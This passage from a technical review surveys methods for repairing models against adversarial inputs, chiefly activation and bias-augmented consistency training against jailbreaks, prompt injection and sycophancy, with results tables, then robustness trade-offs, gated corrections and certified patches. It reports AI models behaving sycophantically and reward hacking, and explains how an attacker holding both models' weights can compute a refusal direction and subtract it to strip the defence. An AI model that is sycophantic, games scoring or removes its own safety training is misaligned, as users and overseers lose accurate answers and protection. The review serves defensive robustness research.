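| Model | Jailbreak success: original | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered: original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% | 19.4% | 9.5% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% | 19.1% | 10.5% | 83.9% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 57.8% | 27.0% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 89.2% |
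| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% | 47.5% | 14.7% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 38.1% | 5.7% | 93.8% | 88.3% | 75.5% |

BCT blocked more jailbreaks than ACT on every model, but ACT preserved more answers to harmless requests. On Gemini, BCT cut jailbreak success by about 90%, but the model then refused almost a quarter of the harmless requests. The two harmless sets contain only 191 requests in total, so Gemini's refusal rates are uncertain by several percentage points in either direction. Irpan and colleagues did not train on harmless requests in this experiment, and they expect adding some would reduce unnecessary refusals.

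ACT's effect varied much more between models than BCT's did. It removed 59–67% of successful jailbreaks on the two Gemma 2 models, but only 18–34% on the Gemma 3 models and Gemini.

The jailbreak scores measure only whether the model gave harmful help, not how closely its reply resembles the clean output. In one published example, the prompt told Gemini to play a boastful expert who never declines a question. After BCT, Gemini refused flatly, much as it would refuse the plain request. After ACT, it stayed in character but withheld the instructions, which blocked the attack but did not resemble the clean output.

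ACT and BCT performed about equally on sycophancy. Gemma 3 27B resisted the user's wrong suggestion on 67.8% of questions before training, 80.1% after ACT and 79.5% after BCT, and its MMLU score rose slightly with both methods. Gemini resisted on 86.0% of questions before training, and neither method changed that by more than about three percentage points.

When trained with the ACT and BCT losses together, Gemini had a jailbreak success rate of 6.6% and answered 75.7% of harmless requests, almost the same as with BCT alone. The ACT loss had a weight of 0.0001 and the BCT loss a weight of 1, so BCT may have dominated the training. A better balance might help, but *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also found no benefit from mixing consistency methods or applying them one after another.

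Irpan and colleagues also tested whether ACT needs to train every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, training all the layers raised resistance to wrong suggestions from 48.9% to 64.0%, while training only the later half raised it to 60.0%, about three quarters of the gain. MMLU fell by 2.4 points with all the layers and by 1.0 with the later half, though the margins of error for the two scores overlap. They prefer training every layer because it gave the better combined score, but someone who cares most about clean behaviour might choose the later half. The test covered only sycophancy, so the result may differ for jailbreaks.

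### Results on reasoning models

In May 2026, Shah and colleagues compared the two methods on five open reasoning models. For jailbreaks, they trained each model on about 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts. For prompt injection, they used 500 pairs and 500 harmless prompts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text the model is supposed to process, such as a document to summarise. Restoration matters more here than for jailbreaks, because the user has asked for something legitimate and should still get it.

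They tested each model with fixed attacks and with an adaptive attacker, a small language model they trained by reinforcement learning to defeat that defended model. The attacker had eight attempts at each injection and 40 at each jailbreak, and a case counted as a success if any attempt worked. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded in at least 88% of cases for every model. Each table cell gives the attack success rate with ACT, then with BCT.

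| Model | Fixed injections | Adaptive injections | Fixed jailbreaks | Adaptive jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.7% / 0.6% | 63.0% / 80.6% | 2.4% / 51.0% | 14% / 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% / 0.4% | 59.3% / 94.4% | 0.0% / 18.4% | 0% / 30% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29.6% / 4.4% | 37.0% / 57.4% | 4.5% / 0.0% | 1% / 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 16.5% / 13.6% | 49.5% / 42.6% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 0% / 15% |
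| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.0% / 0.1% | 96.3% / 98.1% | 11.2% / 14.3% | 33% / 57% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT was much better than ACT against the fixed injections, but ACT was better against the adaptive attacker's injections.

ACT's advantage there was in blocking attacks. Shah and colleagues also counted the examples in which the model ignored the injection and completed the user's task on at least one of the eight attempts. On GPT-OSS-20B this share was 68.5% with BCT and 39.8% with ACT, the same as with no defence. On Qwen3-1.7B it was 39.8% with BCT and 67.6% with ACT. Comparing the methods by attack success alone would therefore be misleading for an owner who wants to recover the clean output.

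Neither BCT nor ACT worked well against injections on Phi-4-reasoning. The adaptive attacker succeeded less often against the BCT-trained model, but BCT reduced accuracy on the same kind of task without injections from 69.6% to 6.7%. With ACT, that accuracy was 66.8%.

On Gemma-4-E4B-it, both defences stopped almost every fixed injection, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on nearly every example. Shah and colleagues suggest that the defences might have been stronger with other training settings or a greater loss of clean performance.

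Even with the preservation loss, ACT reduced general ability. The models trained against jailbreaks lost between 2.7 and 7.9 points on MMLU with ACT, and between 0.4 and 2.4 with BCT. GPT-OSS-20B had the largest drop, from 83.1% to 75.2% with ACT. The scoring counts an answer as wrong if the model runs out of space before finishing its reasoning, so part of the drop may come from longer reasoning rather than lost knowledge.

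### Why the rankings differ

The ranking of BCT and ACT can reverse when only the model changes. Gupta and colleagues trained models with both methods on the same questions and tested them in the same way. On Gemma-2-2B, BCT removed at least three quarters of the cases in which the model followed a wrong suggestion of the trained kind, while ACT removed about half. On Llama-3.1-8B, ACT removed more than BCT. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each method kept its own LoRA placement and number of updates. Both models answered without writing out any reasoning, so reasoning can't fully explain why Irpan's and Shah's results disagree.

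Reasoning probably explains part of the difference between ACT and BCT. ACT trains the hidden states just before the reasoning starts, whereas BCT trains the model to refuse at the end of a particular line of reasoning. Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing a defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the original model had decided to help. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, but most of the BCT models complied. With ACT, Qwen3-8B refused all 82 test prompts even when the replacement also included the first sentence of a harmful answer.

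Gautam and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They forced the replies of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B to open with agreement to a harmful request. BCT eliminated the effect of these openings, while ACT was not a workable defence. The results differ because the two groups used different training pairs. Shah and colleagues trained on rewritten requests, which change the activations just before the reply. Gautam and colleagues trained on the forced openings, which come after the prompt. A transformer's activations at the prompt depend only on the prompt, so the openings did not change them and ACT had almost nothing to correct.

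The type of attack also matters, since ACT's advantage over BCT was clearest against the adaptive attacker, which Irpan and colleagues did not use. But the type of attack can't explain Shah's results on Qwen3-1.7B, where fixed jailbreaks succeeded 2.4% of the time with ACT and 51.0% with BCT.

BCT may have had too little data in that case. Irpan and colleagues trained on at least 830 jailbreak pairs per model, compared with about 100 in Shah's study. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, BCT needed at least 2,000 examples to reduce sycophancy significantly. However, 100 pairs were enough for BCT to stop every fixed jailbreak on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning.

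Shah and colleagues also used a preservation loss for both methods, while Irpan and colleagues used none. This loss could have weakened BCT as a defence by discouraging broad refusal, but nobody has run either study's comparison with and without it. Shah's harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and the study doesn't report how often the trained models refused harmless requests that look harmful. ACT's low jailbreak rates may therefore have come with more unnecessary refusals than in Irpan's experiments.

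The studies also chose their final models by different rules. Irpan and colleagues used the harmonic mean of safety s and helpfulness b,

2sb / (s + b)

where s is the share of attacks that fail and b is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. They applied the rule to separate validation data, but the test results for Gemini show what it favours. BCT scores 83.9 and ACT scores 72.8. A BCT model with the same safety would still outrank ACT if it answered only 60% of harmless requests. This rule accepts many refusals in return for safety, and Irpan and colleagues note that some other BCT settings gave smaller safety gains with less loss of helpfulness.

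Shah and colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on ten harmful requests held out from training. This loss measures the distance between hidden states for ACT and how closely the model reproduces a reply for BCT. Neither directly measures resistance to attack, so the two studies may have compared models at quite different points on the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

The evidence is strongest for the choice of model, because Gupta and colleagues varied the model while keeping the data fixed. No later study has repeated Shah's comparison on reasoning models with an adaptive attacker, so only one study supports ACT's advantage in that setting.

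### When the clean behaviour is a poor target

Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model handled well without an attack. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) instead applied consistency training to models they had fine-tuned to behave badly in particular ways, with 20 runs for each method and behaviour. In the models trained to be sycophantic, ACT increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0. The models' replies to clean prompts often already showed the bad behaviour, so training spread it to more prompts.

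Consistency training can help even when the original is faulty. The same methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work, by 55.2 points with ACT and 48.5 with BCT. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is harder to remove because it follows a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking takes many forms and may disappear when the prompt changes. Across their consistency methods, the rise in sycophancy almost vanished in Llama models that were already instruction-tuned, so the risk is greatest early in a model's development.

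Restoring the clean answer can also discard useful information, because consistency training rewards a model for ignoring a user's suggestion even when the suggestion is right. Gupta and colleagues gave models correct or incorrect suggestions on questions the models had got wrong without help. Training with ACT, BCT and two other methods reduced the influence of both kinds of suggestion by about the same amount, with the drop for correct suggestions ranging from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for incorrect ones. The standard tests can't detect this loss because they use only incorrect suggestions. A preservation set would need to include examples in which users correct the model's mistakes, with the corrected answer as the target.

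Training a model to resist one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train Gemma-3-27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Its frustration scores fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but jailbreak success rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, even when it should have refused. Anyone who repairs one weakness therefore needs to retest the model for others.

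### The direction that ACT learns

ACT and BCT can produce similar answers through different internal changes. In Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, ACT kept the hidden states for wrapped and clean prompts close together. BCT moved them further apart while making the replies more alike. BCT therefore trained the model to give the right reply without removing the perturbation.

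Gautam and colleagues found a similar split in Gemma-3-4B. They compared ACT with two related methods, one that matches attention patterns and one that matches states inside the feed-forward blocks. All three shifted the model's activations in similar directions. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs at some points in the network and opposed to theirs in deeper layers. Copying a single middle-layer activation from a model trained by one of the three methods into the original model recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where only the trained model had resisted the user's suggestion.

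Shah and colleagues measured the shift that ACT produces on jailbreaks. At each layer, they subtracted the original model's hidden states from the ACT model's, averaged the differences over the training jailbreaks and the shared tokens, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction v. They then added αv to the original model's activations at later layers, or subtracted it from the ACT model's. The factor α sets the strength of the change. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B refused.

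| Strength α | Jailbreaks, original model plus αv | Jailbreaks, ACT model minus αv | Harmless prompts, original model plus αv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 94.9% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 61.2% | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.7% |

At a strength of 10, the original model refused every jailbreak and the ACT model refused almost none, nearly the reverse of their earlier behaviour. Shah and colleagues read the ACT model's replies and confirmed that they gave real help with the harmful requests.

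The result was less clean on the other models. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same exchange at a strength of 20, but adding the direction also made it refuse 56% of harmless prompts. The effect was partial on the remaining three models. Gemma-4-E4B-it still refused 98% of jailbreaks after the direction was subtracted at a strength of 10, and larger strengths began to produce empty replies. Shah and colleagues tried strengths as high as 400 on GPT-OSS-20B without finding a clean exchange.

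A single direction may work so well on the Qwen3 models because they refuse the clean prompt in every jailbreak pair. The corrections for different rewrites would then all include a shift towards refusal, which averaging preserves. If so, much of ACT's protection on these models comes from a general push towards refusal rather than recovering what was specific to each request. Shah and colleagues did not look for a similar direction in the models trained against prompt injection, where the correct response is to carry out the user's task.

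An attacker who can write to activations can use the direction to remove the defence. Anyone with the weights of both the original and the ACT model can compute the direction from a set of jailbreak prompts, then subtract it while the model runs. ACT's resistance to rewritten prompts is therefore not evidence that it resists direct changes to activations, and the ACT-trained Qwen3-8B clearly did not resist them.

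Consistency training may also leave a model vulnerable to perturbations in its later layers. Gupta and colleagues studied a small set of attention heads (parts of the model that move information between tokens) that carry a suggested answer to the point where the model chooses its own. After consistency training, resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt still corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors that suggestions caused, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. ACT had made most of its changes in earlier layers and left these heads in use. A perturbation added after those layers could therefore reach the heads without passing through most of the repair, though Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

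## Limiting and measuring the cost on clean inputs

Most of the repairs described so far reduce clean performance, even when training includes a preservation loss. Some of this drop may be unavoidable with any method, but a better design could remove the rest.

### When a trade-off is forced

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) constructs a task in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers with a label y of +1 or −1. The first number equals y with probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d numbers comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Because η is small, each of these d numbers alone barely predicts the label, but their average predicts it very well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

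Suppose an attacker can change every number by 2η, or 0.06. The attacker can then shift the mean of the weak numbers from ηy to −ηy, which is their mean for the other class, and a classifier that relies on their average is right about 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot turn the first number from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only that number is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

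Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can escape this conflict. If its clean error is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most

pδ / (1 − p)

With p = 95%, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The bound holds regardless of the amount of training data, because some attacked inputs look the same as clean inputs from the other class. When an input's first number is correct and the attacker shifts its weak numbers, it looks like a clean input from the other class whose first number is wrong. Only 5% of clean inputs have a wrong first number, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs correctly. These matching inputs make up 95% of all attacked inputs, and a fifth of 95%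 is 19%.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the changed inputs in this task are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. The task's probabilities support the objection. With the numbers above, a typical attacked input is more than three million times as likely to belong to the other class as to its original one, so the attack is closer to replacing the dog with an ostrich than to adding a faint pattern to the dog's picture.

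In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They call data r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier can then assign each input to the class with the nearest member. A clean input changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so this classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. The task that Tsipras and colleagues built isn't r-separated, because its two classes follow normal distributions, which have no outer limit and therefore overlap.

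Yang and colleagues measured the distance between images with different labels in four datasets, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two such training images were 0.212 apart, while attacks in experiments usually change pixels by at most 0.031. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they removed three faulty examples out of 73,257.

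The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it. The proof also uses every possible input in each class, and a finite dataset may lack the rare pairs that lie close together. Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed that a perfect classifier might exist. They argue that networks may still get their accuracy from fragile features, in which case robust training would lower that accuracy.

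Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the loss in clean accuracy comes from poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network got 99.8% of clean training images right but only 83.5% of clean test images, compared with 93.8% of test images for ordinary training. They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With TRADES on SVHN, this raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so the trade-off at that point was not forced. On CIFAR-10, though, dropout gave the most robust TRADES network almost four points under attack but only 0.2 on clean images, leaving its clean accuracy nine points below that of ordinary training. For small changes to benchmark images, the loss therefore looks avoidable in principle, but nobody in this exchange showed how to avoid all of it.

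### From pixels to activations

The separation theorem holds for any measure of distance, so a designer can apply it to the activations at one layer. Clean activations with different reference outputs must then be at least 2r apart, where r is the limit on the attack. Images with very different pixels may fail this condition, because the lower part of the network may give them nearly the same activation. The designer can check the condition by finding, for each stored clean activation, the nearest one with a different reference output. If an attacker can change activations by more than half the smallest of these distances, some loss is unavoidable at that layer.

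In a language model, the reference output is a probability distribution, which changes slightly with almost any change in the activation, so two clean activations can be extremely close and still have different references. The designer has to decide first which output differences matter, such as whether the model refuses, then group the clean activations by those differences and measure the separation between the groups.

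An attacker who can change activations without a size limit can replace the activation for a dog image with the one for an ostrich image. A module that receives only this activation cannot both repair the attack and preserve the network's behaviour on the clean ostrich image. The objection about improper adversarial examples no longer applies, because the input is still a picture of a dog.

Freezing the backbone can also cause a loss that retraining would avoid. In the task with one strong number and many weak ones, if the lower part of the network passes on only the average of the weak numbers, a module placed after it receives no robust feature, whatever its training objective. Moving the module to an earlier layer might solve the problem.

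### Penalties and anchor examples

A KL penalty discourages a repair from changing the network's output probabilities, but there is little direct evidence of how well it preserves clean behaviour. Kishore's correction module for ordinary mistakes left the MMLU score unchanged at both penalty weights, so comparing the weights does not show the penalty's effect. LoRA lowered the score, but Kishore describes no KL penalty for LoRA, so either the penalty or the form of the module could explain the difference.

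In an exploratory variant, Kishore placed a smaller module at layer 7 of the 35-layer model and trained it with the KL penalty. The model then answered 30 of the 60 exam questions correctly and still got four of six MMLU questions right. A second stage trained the module, without the KL penalty, to prefer correct answers over the original model's wrong ones. The exam score stayed at 30, but MMLU accuracy fell to 13% on a sample of 30 questions. The module that corrects logits went through the same two stages without damage. Kishore suggests that errors in the layer 7 correction spread because 27 further layers process it. This was a single run with tiny tests, but it is a reason to keep the penalty in every stage of training.

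Anchor examples are specific clean cases that training must not break. Sanchez (2026) used them in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* while training an adapter on facts that Qwen3 models know but rank below censored alternatives. These misrankings are ordinary errors, not the result of attacks. The adapter, which has 786,432 parameters, comes after the last layer. Each run trained it on 15 suppressed facts and ten anchors from general knowledge. An anchor adds no loss as long as the log-probability of its true completion exceeds that of every false one by at least 0.1.

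None of the anchors regressed on models with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. However, the adapter had trained on these same ten facts, so the result is weak evidence about other facts. The anchor loss also allows large changes, since it stays at zero even if the repair cuts the true completion's lead from 5 to 0.2. A KL penalty would register that change.

Checks of this kind can miss a complete breakdown. When Sanchez applied the adapter at every token position while generating text with the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter model, the output was incoherent. Each altered state fed into the next step, and the errors built up. Applying the adapter only at the position of the next token gave coherent text on the three questions Sanchez tried. If a model writes long replies, the anchors should therefore include whole replies as well as single completions.

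Sanchez also compared a "gated" adapter with a plain linear one, and neither was consistently better. The gated version corrected 29%, 11% and 39% of unseen facts on the three models, and the linear version 23%, 23% and 25%. The gate multiplies values inside the adapter but doesn't decide whether to apply the correction, so both versions process clean inputs too.

### Applying the correction only when needed

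A gate that detects attacks can leave most clean inputs exactly as they were. If s(x) is 1 when the gate suspects an attack and 0 otherwise, the next layer receives

h + s(x) · c(h)

where c(h) is the correction. Without a gate, one setting has to suit every input. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, add a "safety direction" to the activation of the last prompt token in every prompt, harmful or not. They found that changing about 5% of the activation's entries worked almost as well as changing all of them. But the strength of the change still applies to everyone, and Shen and colleagues note that raising it can make the model refuse more borderline harmless prompts.

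The value of a gate depends on how often it fires and how common attacks are. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on clean inputs and 5% accurate under attack. The gate fires on 3% of clean inputs, where the correction lowers accuracy from 95% to 85%. Clean accuracy becomes

0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 85% = 94.7%

The gate also fires on 90% of attacked inputs, and the correction restores 80% of those. Of the attacked inputs it misses, 5% are right anyway. Robust accuracy becomes

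0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 5% = 72.5%

The repair gains 67.5 percentage points on attacked inputs and loses 0.3 on clean ones. If a share q of all inputs is attacked, it gives more correct answers overall when 67.5q is greater than 0.3(1 − q), which means

q > 0.3 / (0.3 + 67.5) = 0.44%

If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacked, the repair gains about 68 correct answers and loses about 30. If only ten are attacked, it gains about seven and still loses about 30. If the classifier applied the same correction to every input, clean accuracy would be 85% and robust accuracy 80%, and the repair would produce a net gain in correct answers only if more than 11.8% of inputs were attacked.

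This calculation counts every mistake equally. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 0.04%. It also assumes that attackers don't learn to avoid the gate. If they learned to avoid it so well that it caught only 10% of attacks, the repair would gain only 7.5 points under attack and the break-even share would rise to 3.8%. If they avoided it completely, only the loss on clean inputs would remain.

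### A drift gate for CLIP

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, built a gate for CLIP that uses random noise to look for attacks. Weak noise moves an attacked image's vector slightly less than a clean image's, so earlier work treated unusual stability as a sign of attack. Malik and colleagues found that strong noise moves the attacked image's vector more, and that this separates the two groups much more clearly. They suggest that an attack places the vector in a small, fragile region, where it stays under weak noise but is pushed out by strong noise.

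Their gate adds random noise of up to 24 on the 0–255 scale to each pixel value, runs the image encoder again and measures how far the image's vector has moved. If the distance is above 0.85, the system applies an existing correction. One such correction, a counterattack, changes the image to push its vector away from its original position. Another, noise averaging, changes the activation itself. It averages the vectors of ten noisy copies of the image, then moves the original vector towards and past that average, by 1.4 times the distance between them.

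The table gives averages over eight datasets. The last column applies the break-even calculation to the accuracies that Malik and colleagues report.

| Correction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.01% | |
| Counterattack on every image | 21.3% | 70.9% | 44% |
| Counterattack with a weak-noise gate | 61.7% | 69.7% | 17% |
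| Counterattack with the strong-noise gate | 73.2% | 69.6% | 4% |
| Noise averaging on every image | 55.2% | 73.9% | 22% |
| Noise averaging with the strong-noise gate | 72.9% | 72.6% | 4% |

The strong-noise gate preserves much more clean accuracy than the weak-noise gate and loses almost no robust accuracy. Malik and colleagues summarise each method by the average of the two accuracies, which is the overall accuracy if half of all images are attacked. Most systems face far fewer attacks, so the loss on clean images deserves more weight. Even with the better gate, a system would make fewer mistakes with no defence if only one image in a hundred were attacked.

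The gate left 90.3% of clean images unchanged. The counterattack's 2.9-point loss in accuracy therefore came entirely from the other 9.7%, on which accuracy must have fallen by about 30 points. A gentler correction might reduce this loss as much as a more precise gate would.

Malik and colleagues chose the threshold on the same eight datasets they report, which favours the gate. But the gains also appeared on ImageNet and four variants of it, where the counterattack's average of clean and robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 66.2%. A more serious limitation is that the attacks targeted undefended CLIP and weren't designed to keep the drift low. The gate also doesn't work on CLIP encoders trained to resist attacks, such as FARE, because clean and attacked images drift by similar amounts in them.

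The gate would also miss some direct changes to activations. If an attacker adds the same vector d to the encoder's raw output on every run, d appears in both the original and the noisy result. It cancels when the gate subtracts one from the other, so the measured drift is the same as for a clean image.

Weak attacks are another difficulty, as Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, found. With drift alone, a low threshold interferes with clean images and a high one misses small attacks. Their method measures the drift under weak noise and under strong noise, then computes

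r = (strong drift − weak drift) / weak drift

The method adds to this a measure of how much the class probabilities change when the image is slightly shifted or similarly altered. The probabilities usually stay stable for clean images, so the sum better separates them from weakly attacked ones. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the method applies noise averaging.

The method also adjusts the strength of the correction for each image by setting the noise size to 0.03 + 0.042r. An image with drifts of 0.4 and 0.6 has r = 0.5 and gets noise of size 0.051, while one with drifts of 0.2 and 0.6 has r = 2 and gets 0.114. This avoids overcorrecting weak attacks. Robust accuracy stayed near 60% across 12 datasets as the largest pixel change grew from 1 to 16. However, the attacks were again designed without accounting for the defence, and one of the 12 datasets, Caltech256, was also used to calibrate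 the formula.

### Interpolating with the original weights

When a repair changes the model's weights, the owner can move them part of the way back. With original weights θ₀ and trained weights θ₁, the mixed model uses

θ = (1 − w)θ₀ + wθ₁

where w is between 0 and 1. For a LoRA update this means multiplying the product BA by w. Multiplying both B and A by one half would leave only a quarter of the update.

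Mixing weakens both the repair and its side effects. In the earlier example, the module shrinks the activation entry h₂ by a fraction a, and training without a preservation loss gave a = 1. The network answers correctly on the attacked input only if a is above 1/3, and on the clean input only if a is below 1/2. Mixing that module into the original network with weight w gives a = w, so w = 0.4 gets both answers right, while w = 0.1 preserves the clean answer but gets the attacked input wrong again.

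Gu and colleagues chose w so that commonsense accuracy fell by no more than 0.05. In three of the six models it fell by 0.04 or 0.05, at or near the limit. The maths test GSM8K is a better check because it wasn't used to choose w. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.01 to 0.05 in five models and rose by 0.09 in the sixth. The main results compare the original model with the mixed one, so they don't show how much clean performance the mixing recovered.

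### Confining the correction to unused directions

A designer can also build preservation into the correction. Suppose Q is the projection onto all the directions that clean activations never use, known as their null space. The correction

c(h) = AQh

is zero for every clean activation, whatever values training gives the matrix A.

In the earlier example where clean activations always have two equal entries, Q keeps only the part in which the entries differ. It turns the clean activation (1, 1) into (0, 0), so the correction is zero. It turns the attacked activation (0.7, 1.3) into (−0.3, 0.3), which A can convert into any correction the designer wants. Choosing A = −I, where I is the identity matrix, removes this unusual part, as PCA projection does. AlphaSteer (2025) instead learns a matrix that turns the unusual part into a push towards refusal.

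Real activations rarely leave any direction completely unused. If activations have 4,096 entries and the designer collects more than 4,096 varied clean examples, their activations will usually span the whole space. The designer then has to count directions with very little clean variation as unused. Suppose the part of a clean activation in these directions has 1% of its squared length, and so a tenth of its length. If A makes that part five times longer, the correction is half as long as the clean activation. The guarantee is therefore only approximate, and a new kind of clean input may use directions that the collected examples didn't.

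The constraint prevents any correction of an attack that stays within the directions clean inputs use. It also doesn't make up for attacks missing from the training data. AlphaSteer, for example, was weak against other jailbreaks when trained on GCG alone.

### Measuring more than average accuracy

Kishore's results show why a repair should be evaluated by its negative flip rate as well as its accuracy. The module and the original model each got 125 of 200 MMLU questions right, but as many as 75 right answers could have turned wrong while 75 wrong ones turned right. Kishore also describes the exam score of 32 out of 60 as correcting 53.3% of the model's errors, but the model had already answered seven questions correctly. If the module also got those seven right, it fixed 25 of 53 errors, or 47%. Counting how many answers changed in each direction would show how many errors the module fixed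 and how many it introduced on each test.

Accuracy and stability are also separate in unrepaired models. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) measured how often a wrong suggestion overturned a correct answer. SmolLM3-3B answered 68.5% of questions correctly without a suggestion, but an explicit wrong suggestion overturned every correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted 95.3% of wrong suggestions. A preservation test should therefore score responses to suggestions separately from ordinary accuracy.

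A repair can change the network's probabilities without changing any label. The designer can detect this by computing the KL divergence from the original network's probabilities on clean inputs held out from training. The largest values need checking as well as the average, because if 990 of 1,000 inputs have a divergence of zero and the other ten have a divergence of 1, the average is only 0.01. In a language model, the comparison should cover the whole reply. Gu and colleagues found that when they perturbed activations at every step, the divergence grew steadily from token to token, so a test of the first token would miss most of it. The effect of a faulty correction applied at every step could build up in the same way.

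When measuring refusals, the choice of harmless requests matters more than their number. Shen and colleagues measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions that rarely resemble harmful requests, so their test can miss the refusals of borderline requests they warn about. After latent adversarial training, for example, extra refusals appeared on OR-Bench but not on the easier requests GPT-4 had written. Consistency-trained models also need testing on borderline requests, because models trained with ACT and BCT differed in how many benign requests they answered.

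Average accuracy can also hide damage to a small group. If a class makes up 1% of the inputs and its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes evidence that adversarial training can create severe differences in accuracy and robustness between groups of data. It also cites a study in which adjusting the weight of each class during training lowered overall performance. Yang and colleagues recommend retaining accuracy on each class separately.

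A gate's false alarm rate needs the same breakdown by group. In the worked example the gate fired on 3% of clean inputs, but it might fire on 30% of a group of unusual images, such as photographs taken at night. If that group is 5% of the data, it accounts for half of all false alarms. Accuracy on the group falls by three points, while overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points.

Small tests can't establish that a repair is harmless. If none of n randomly chosen answers changes from right to wrong, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 200 answers, that is 1.5%. For ten, the exact limit is about 26%, and Sanchez's ten anchors are weaker evidence because they were part of the training data. Kishore also reports a reasoning test on which the model got six of eight questions right both before and after the repair, but that score is consistent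 with a true accuracy anywhere from about 41% to 93%.

Detecting a loss of clean accuracy takes far fewer inputs when both networks are tested on the same ones. Suppose the gate in the worked example turns 0.4% of clean answers from right to wrong and 0.1% from wrong to right, for a net loss of 0.3 percentage points. Detecting this loss with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 4,400 inputs if both networks process all of them. With separate test sets, it takes about 85,000 inputs per network. Outputs can change only where the gate fires, so the tester has to compare answers on only about 130 of the 4,400 inputs.

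## Patches that come with a proof

Tests cover only a sample of clean and attacked inputs, so a repaired network may still fail on an input that nobody tried. For some networks, a designer can prove that the repaired network answers correctly for every perturbation in a stated region, and sometimes also that its outputs outside that region are unchanged.

The simplest proof uses the margin m, the gap between the highest score and the next one. Suppose a change of length 1 in the activation can change the gap between the winning class and any other by at most K. If the correction leaves a remainder of length r, the answer holds as long as

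Kr < m

With m = 2 and K = 4, the remainder must be shorter than 0.5, so the correction must shorten a perturbation of length 1.5 by more than two thirds. The same bound applies to clean inputs, where a correction that moves this activation by less than 0.5 cannot change the network's answer.

Both r and K are hard to establish. The bound on r has to hold for every perturbation in the region, not just on average. The stability results for Shin and colleagues' module don't provide such a bound, because an attack also moves the state the module settles towards.

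A designer can bound K by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector, but this bound is often far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of the activation and halves the second, the next layer does the reverse, and the margin is the first entry of the result. Each layer can stretch a vector by a factor of 2, so the product gives K = 4, but the two layers cancel out and the true K is 1. With a margin of 2, using K = 4 guarantees the answer only for remainders below 0.5, although any remainder below 2 would be safe. Verification tools get better bounds by analysing the whole network within one limited region.

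### Training a patch until it passes

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents PatchPro, a repair method built around such a tool. PatchPro starts with images that an attack has successfully changed. It defines a robustness region around each clean original, containing every image in which no pixel value differs from the original's by more than r. It aims to prove that the repaired network gives every image in the region the original's label.

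1. Each region gets its own patch, usually a single linear layer, and the method adds the patch's output to the network's scores. The original weights stay frozen.
2. For each wrong class, a verification tool called DeepPoly computes a linear function of the pixels that is never below the wrong class's score minus the right one's, anywhere in the region.
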